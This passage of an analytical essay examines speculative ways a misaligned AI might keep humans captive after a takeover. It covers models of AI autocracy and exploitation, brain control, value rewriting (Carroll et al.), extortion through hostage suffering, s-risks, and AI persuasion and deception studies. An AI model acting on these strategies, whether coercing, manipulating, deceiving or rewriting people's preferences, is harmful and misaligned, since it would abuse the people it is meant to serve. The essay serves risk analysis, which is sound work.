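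Kraus points out that AI developers can pause training, run tests and make changes, which no one could do with evolution. If that training partly worked, an AI might end up wanting something connected with people, such as their approval, even if it didn't care about their welfare.

### Thompson's rational autocrat

*Some economics of artificial super intelligence* (Thompson, 2025) presents the most developed case that a selfish AI would keep people. Thompson imagines an AI that gives no weight to human welfare but wants something humans produce, such as zinc. In one version of the model, people are trapped under a single AI far too strong to resist.

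In each period the AI can trade with people, steal everything, or tax them, which means taking only part of what they make. It never trades, because taxing gets it more. If it steals, it gains S the first time but only s in each later period, because people who expect to lose everything stop producing much. If it taxes, it gains T every period. S is larger than T, and T is larger than s. The AI values a gain in the next period at δ times the same gain now, where δ is between 0 and 1. It prefers taxing when:

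δ(S − s) ≥ S − T

Suppose S is 10, T is 6 and s is 2. Taxing is then better if δ is at least 0.5. With δ at 0.9, taxing forever is worth 60 to the AI and stealing is worth 28. Thompson expects an AI to be patient, since it can back itself up and has no natural lifespan. It would therefore rule as a "rational autocrat" and might look after people to protect its income.

This result depends on people working less when they have nothing to gain, which direct control could change. If the AI altered people so that they wanted to make zinc whether or not they kept any, s might rise from 2 to 9. With δ still at 0.9, stealing would be worth 91, compared with 60 for taxing. Once s is as large as T, taxing is never better, however patient the AI is. The AI would still have to feed its workers and keep them healthy, but it would have no reason to leave them anything more.

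Thompson has a separate model in which people can bargain. In this model, the AI has only one chance to take from them, so it has no long-term income to protect. People respond by producing just enough for themselves, so stealing is hardly worth the effort. If the AI is patient enough, it pays them in advance to produce more. Thompson adapted this idea from research on banditry in precolonial west central Africa.

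That bargaining power disappears if people can't refuse to work. Someone with an electrode that makes them crave the zinc works can't credibly threaten to stay at home. A severe enough threat of pain would also get them to work. Thompson's model leaves out both direct control and threats of this kind. Since direct control takes a lot of setup, an AI with only one chance to take from people might find threats easier.

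Thompson briefly discusses slavery, and argues that a patient AI would give its slaves food, healthcare and education if these raised their output, and that its self-interest would protect them from "gratuitous cruelty". But self-interest would not protect them from cruelty that benefits the AI, and in Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model, coercion makes people work harder. Both models only show what follows from their assumptions, and nobody has observed an AI in either position.

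### Keeping people to work

If an AI did want human labour for decades, direct control would probably suit it, though threats might take fewer resources for simple, short-term work.

It is harder to predict how these workers would feel. In *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, Sotala and Gloor (2017) discuss a similar question about brain emulations, hypothetical copies of human minds running on computers. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has pointed out that anxious or unhappy emulations might be the most productive. The economist Robin Hanson expects emulations to spend most of their time working but to be generally happy. Sotala and Gloor reply that Hanson's forecast relies on a lucky match between what is profitable and what feels good.

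An AI could adjust the mood of human captives in the same way, keeping whichever mood made them most productive. Sotala and Gloor suggest that this might favour bad feelings, at least in artificial workers. They draw on the psychologist Barbara Fredrickson's theory that negative emotions prompt specific responses, such as running away, while positive ones encourage play and exploration, which build skills and friendships over time. An AI that planned all the work itself might gain little from workers who played and explored.

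This seems most plausible for simple, closely supervised jobs. For careful work, Fenoaltea's history of slavery suggests that fear harms output, so the AI would have more reason to make the work pleasant.

Better technology could also end the demand for human labour. Sotala and Gloor quote an argument by Ben West that people who cause suffering are mostly "not evil, just lazy", so they stop when an easier method comes along. Machines have already reduced the demand for forced labour. But an AI that no longer needed its captives might kill them rather than free them.

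### When approval or happiness is the goal

An AI might instead want people to be in a certain state of mind. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom imagines an AI whose goal is to make us smile. It might paralyse our faces into permanent grins. If we told it not to interfere with our facial muscles, it could stimulate the part of the brain that controls them. If we asked it to make us happy, it might put electrodes in our brains' pleasure centres.

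Bostrom's thought experiment is about how badly an AI can fulfil a goal when it takes the wording literally. It is also the clearest case for direct control, because the altered brain is the AI's goal rather than a means to something else. Pain would usually be useless or counterproductive for such an AI.

How the captives felt would depend on exactly what the AI was trying to produce:

| What the AI tries to increase | An easy way to get it | What the captives might feel |
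|---|---|---|
| Smiles | Fix the face in position | Anything, including terror |
| Presses of a reward button | Make people crave the current | Strong wanting, perhaps without much liking |
| Statements of approval | Threaten people who complain | Fear |
| Sincere approval | Change what people value | Contentment, with their old aims gone |
| Pleasure | Stimulate whatever produces liking | Pleasure, perhaps with little else |

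In the first three rows, the AI could succeed completely even if its captives were miserable. In the last two, it could remove their suffering, though many people would still call their lives bad.

An AI that wanted as much pleasure as possible might not keep human bodies. Bostrom suggests it could copy our minds onto computers, make the copies ecstatic and replay the best minute forever. The original people might never feel any of this.

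*AI 2027* also ends with replacement in the branch where the race to build AI continues. The AI kills almost everyone with biological weapons, then later makes docile creatures that approve of everything, to satisfy some of its drives. These are new creatures, not altered captives, so even if they are content, no one has been relieved of suffering. *AI 2027* describes this scenario as one of many possible futures, so it doesn't show how likely such an outcome is.

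An AI that wants approval might not want humans, because people disagree, get bored and change their minds. Altering eight billion people might be harder than designing something that approves from the start.

### An AI that changes what people want

Even an AI that tries to satisfy people could have a reason to change them. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Micah Carroll and colleagues, 2024) analyses this problem. Mathematical models of AI decisions usually assume that a person's preferences stay fixed, but the paper's model lets them change over time and lets the AI's actions influence them.

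Suppose, with invented numbers, that a woman's satisfaction is 6 on a day when she is free and −4 on a day when she has to sort parts. The AI can alter her so that sorting gives her 10 and freedom gives her nothing. Here are the totals over 100 days:

| Preferences used to judge | Leave her free | Alter her and have her sort parts |
|---|---|---|
| The ones she has each day | 600 | 1,000 |
| The ones she started with | 600 | −400 |

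An AI that adds up her satisfaction day by day will alter her, although she would have objected beforehand. A goal that gives the AI credit for satisfying preferences it created is enough to cause this, even if the AI isn't hostile and doesn't want any sorted parts.

People can change in ways they are later glad of, and an AI that judged everything by the preferences a captive started with would not account for this. If she didn't care about music at the start, the AI would see no value in her coming to love it.

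Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways of defining what the AI should aim for. Each one either encouraged some influence that people wouldn't want or made the AI too cautious to be much use. Their mathematical framework and examples show that an AI given a well-meant goal, defined in an ordinary way, might still try to rewrite people's values. They aren't evidence that any existing AI has set out to do so.

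### Study and preservation

An AI might keep people for the information they contain, which may not require keeping them alive. In AI 2027, robots scan the brains of the dead and store the copies "for future study or revival". A stored scan presumably feels nothing as long as nobody runs it.

Running the copies could cause suffering. Bostrom warns of "mind crime", in which an AI simulates people in enough detail to make them conscious, puts them in various situations to learn about psychology, and then deletes them. Sotala and Gloor add that an AI might simulate the evolution of life on Earth and so repeat the suffering of wild animals. Nobody knows whether a simulated mind can suffer, but if it can, an indifferent AI would have no reason to spare it.

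Direct brain control would often spoil research on living captives. An AI can't learn much about how people normally behave by watching people it has drugged. If it wanted to know how they react to fear or grief, it would have to frighten or bereave them. These captives could suffer terribly without disobeying anyone, because their suffering would come from the research rather than from threats or brain control.

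Preservation would probably be kinder. An AI that wanted a healthy breeding population, as a zoo does, would need food, medicine and secure walls. It might sedate a violent captive but would have little reason to sedate everyone. If it kept people in reserve to repair things after an unexpected failure, it would have a reason to leave their initiative intact, since very docile people might wait for instructions that never came.

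### Suffering as leverage

Pain is best suited to gaining leverage over someone else. If an AI wants something from a rival that cares about human suffering, it could threaten to torture its captives unless the rival gives in. The rival could be another AI or a group of people the first AI hasn't captured.

If the rival would lose 30 units of value by giving in, and would give up 100 to prevent the torture, it should concede when it thinks there is more than a 30% chance that conceding will prevent real suffering. This ignores the effect on future threats. If the AI makes its captives unable to suffer and the rival finds out, that chance falls to zero and the threat fails.

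The AI could try to fake the suffering, since an AI that could control brains and bodies could presumably make contented people scream. But a sensible rival would know this, and would refuse if it thought there was only a 20% chance that the suffering was real. The AI would then have a reason to make its captives really suffer and to prove it, perhaps by letting the rival inspect them. An AI that only wants work, by contrast, has an incentive to suppress the signs of distress.

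Direct control therefore can't replace pain in this case, though it could help to cause pain. An electrode can be used to torture, and a drug could keep a victim from fainting. The main exception is a threat to kill hostages. The rival may care about their lives regardless of how they feel, so the AI could keep them comfortable or asleep until it carried out the threat.

If the rival gives in, the AI might never have to inflict the pain, but giving in could invite more threats. The AI would have much less reason to threaten a rival known never to concede, although the rival might have to prove this by refusing at least once while captives suffered.

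Sotala and Gloor consider this kind of extortion on a much larger scale, with an AI creating huge numbers of suffering minds to pressure another AI. They also see a danger in giving an AI a simple fallback goal as a safety measure in case its main goal fails. If the fallback goal were to reduce suffering, other AIs could coerce it by creating more of it. Yudkowsky has proposed building AIs that never contain a complete description of human values, so that a small error couldn't turn them into AIs that maximise what we hate. Sotala and Gloor think this would also make extortion less likely.

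### How captives fit into suffering risks

Extortion is one example of what Sotala and Gloor call a suffering risk, or s-risk, meaning a risk of severe suffering that would far exceed all the suffering in Earth's history. Mistreating a few million human captives would be horrific, but it wouldn't meet this definition, because the historical total includes the suffering of every animal that has ever lived. Farmers alone slaughtered about 68 billion animals in 2012.

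Artificial minds could far outnumber humans. Sotala and Gloor cite an estimate that a single star could support 10²⁵ minds, about a million billion times the number of people alive now. They worry that an AI might build its own workers with something like pain, if that were the simplest way to guide their behaviour. An AI that replaced its human workers with such machines might end human suffering but greatly increase the total amount of suffering.

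Sotala and Gloor also describe a near miss, in which an AI gets human values mostly right but makes one disastrous mistake. In Victorian London, some people opposed anaesthesia in childbirth because they thought it might cause improper dreams. An AI that learned its values from history could give too much weight to an idea like this. Sotala and Gloor think a slightly wrong utopia might contain much more suffering than a world run by an AI with completely alien goals.

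These are arguments about what could happen, and Sotala and Gloor don't give a probability. An AI that didn't care about people would have no reason to hurt them as an end in itself, so the most worrying AIs may be those that want something from minds like ours, or from others who care about those minds.

### Surveillance and comfort

An AI would probably consider easier methods before operating on anyone's brain. With perfect surveillance, it could use milder threats and avoid punishing the wrong people. It might not even need to punish anyone, because it could see every escape attempt coming and lock the door in time. People would then live with constant frustration instead of pain, although some might still be afraid. The AI would still need another method if it wanted people to work.

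Comfort can also keep people from resisting. In the AI 2027 race scenario, most people lose their jobs but receive a luxurious income, cures for most diseases and extraordinary entertainment. Some pretend to work, and a few are still frightened or unhappy, but most choose the entertainment, and governments keep giving the AI permission to expand. Comfort keeps people passive without electrodes while the AI prepares to kill them.

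Such comfort could make people dependent on it. In the scenario, senior officials come to rely so heavily on an AI adviser that losing it would feel like losing a laptop and a best friend at once. A controller could threaten to withdraw a companion, much as it could a drug. Comfort is less useful when the AI wants people to do hard or unpleasant work, since people who already have everything they want need a reason to do it.

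### Talking people into it

Persuasion is the only one of these alternatives for which we have good measurements of what AI can already do. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In three of them, people rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after exchanging messages with an AI or a person.

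AI shifted people's views by about 13 points more than a chat on a neutral topic did. Ordinary people managed 4.7 points, professional canvassers 6.9, and elite debaters, four of them world champions, 8.3. Coaching the debaters with the AI that had beaten them didn't significantly improve their results. But when the AI could only write messages of human length at human speed, it did no better than the coached debaters.

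The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can say. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and about 12 when the team slowed it down. False claims were about as persuasive as true ones, and people were bad at telling which partners had made things up.

In the fourth experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence, more than three times the 6.6 pence increase from professional canvassers.

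When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. They could no longer detect the human persuaders' effect, and they detected no effect on donations about four and a half months later.

Hidden persuasion changed opinions much less than open persuasion in an experiment reported in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026). In the experiment, 3,160 people had access to chatbots for eight weeks. For one group, the chatbot quietly argued against the user's view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up. This moved their opinions by the equivalent of 1 percentage point. A single openly persuasive conversation at the end of the eight weeks moved another group's opinions by the equivalent of 21 percentage points.

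Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla conclude that earlier experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't force its users to sit through an argument. In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) also finds no evidence that AI persuades people as effectively outside studies as inside them. Unlike a political campaign, a captor can make people listen every day and keep them from hearing anyone who disagrees, so it might matter much less that the effects of persuasion fade.

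On the other hand, wanting to go home is very different from having an opinion on economic policy, and none of these experiments tested whether an AI could talk someone out of a desire that strong. AI 2027 leaves open whether even a superintelligence could persuade a typical person of anything it liked, and the AI in its scenario gains power through fairly ordinary lobbying.

Persuasion also leaves people some room to refuse. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. Captives have less room to refuse if they can't tell which claims are true. An AI could calm them by truthfully explaining how to avoid punishment, which might relieve some of their fear. It could also try to calm them by falsely saying that nobody outside was still alive,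 but that could replace their fear with grief.

Even in Hackenburg's experiments, 52% of the people who initially opposed a policy still didn't support it after talking to an AI. A controller that relied on persuasion would need another way to deal with captives who heard its arguments and still wanted to leave.
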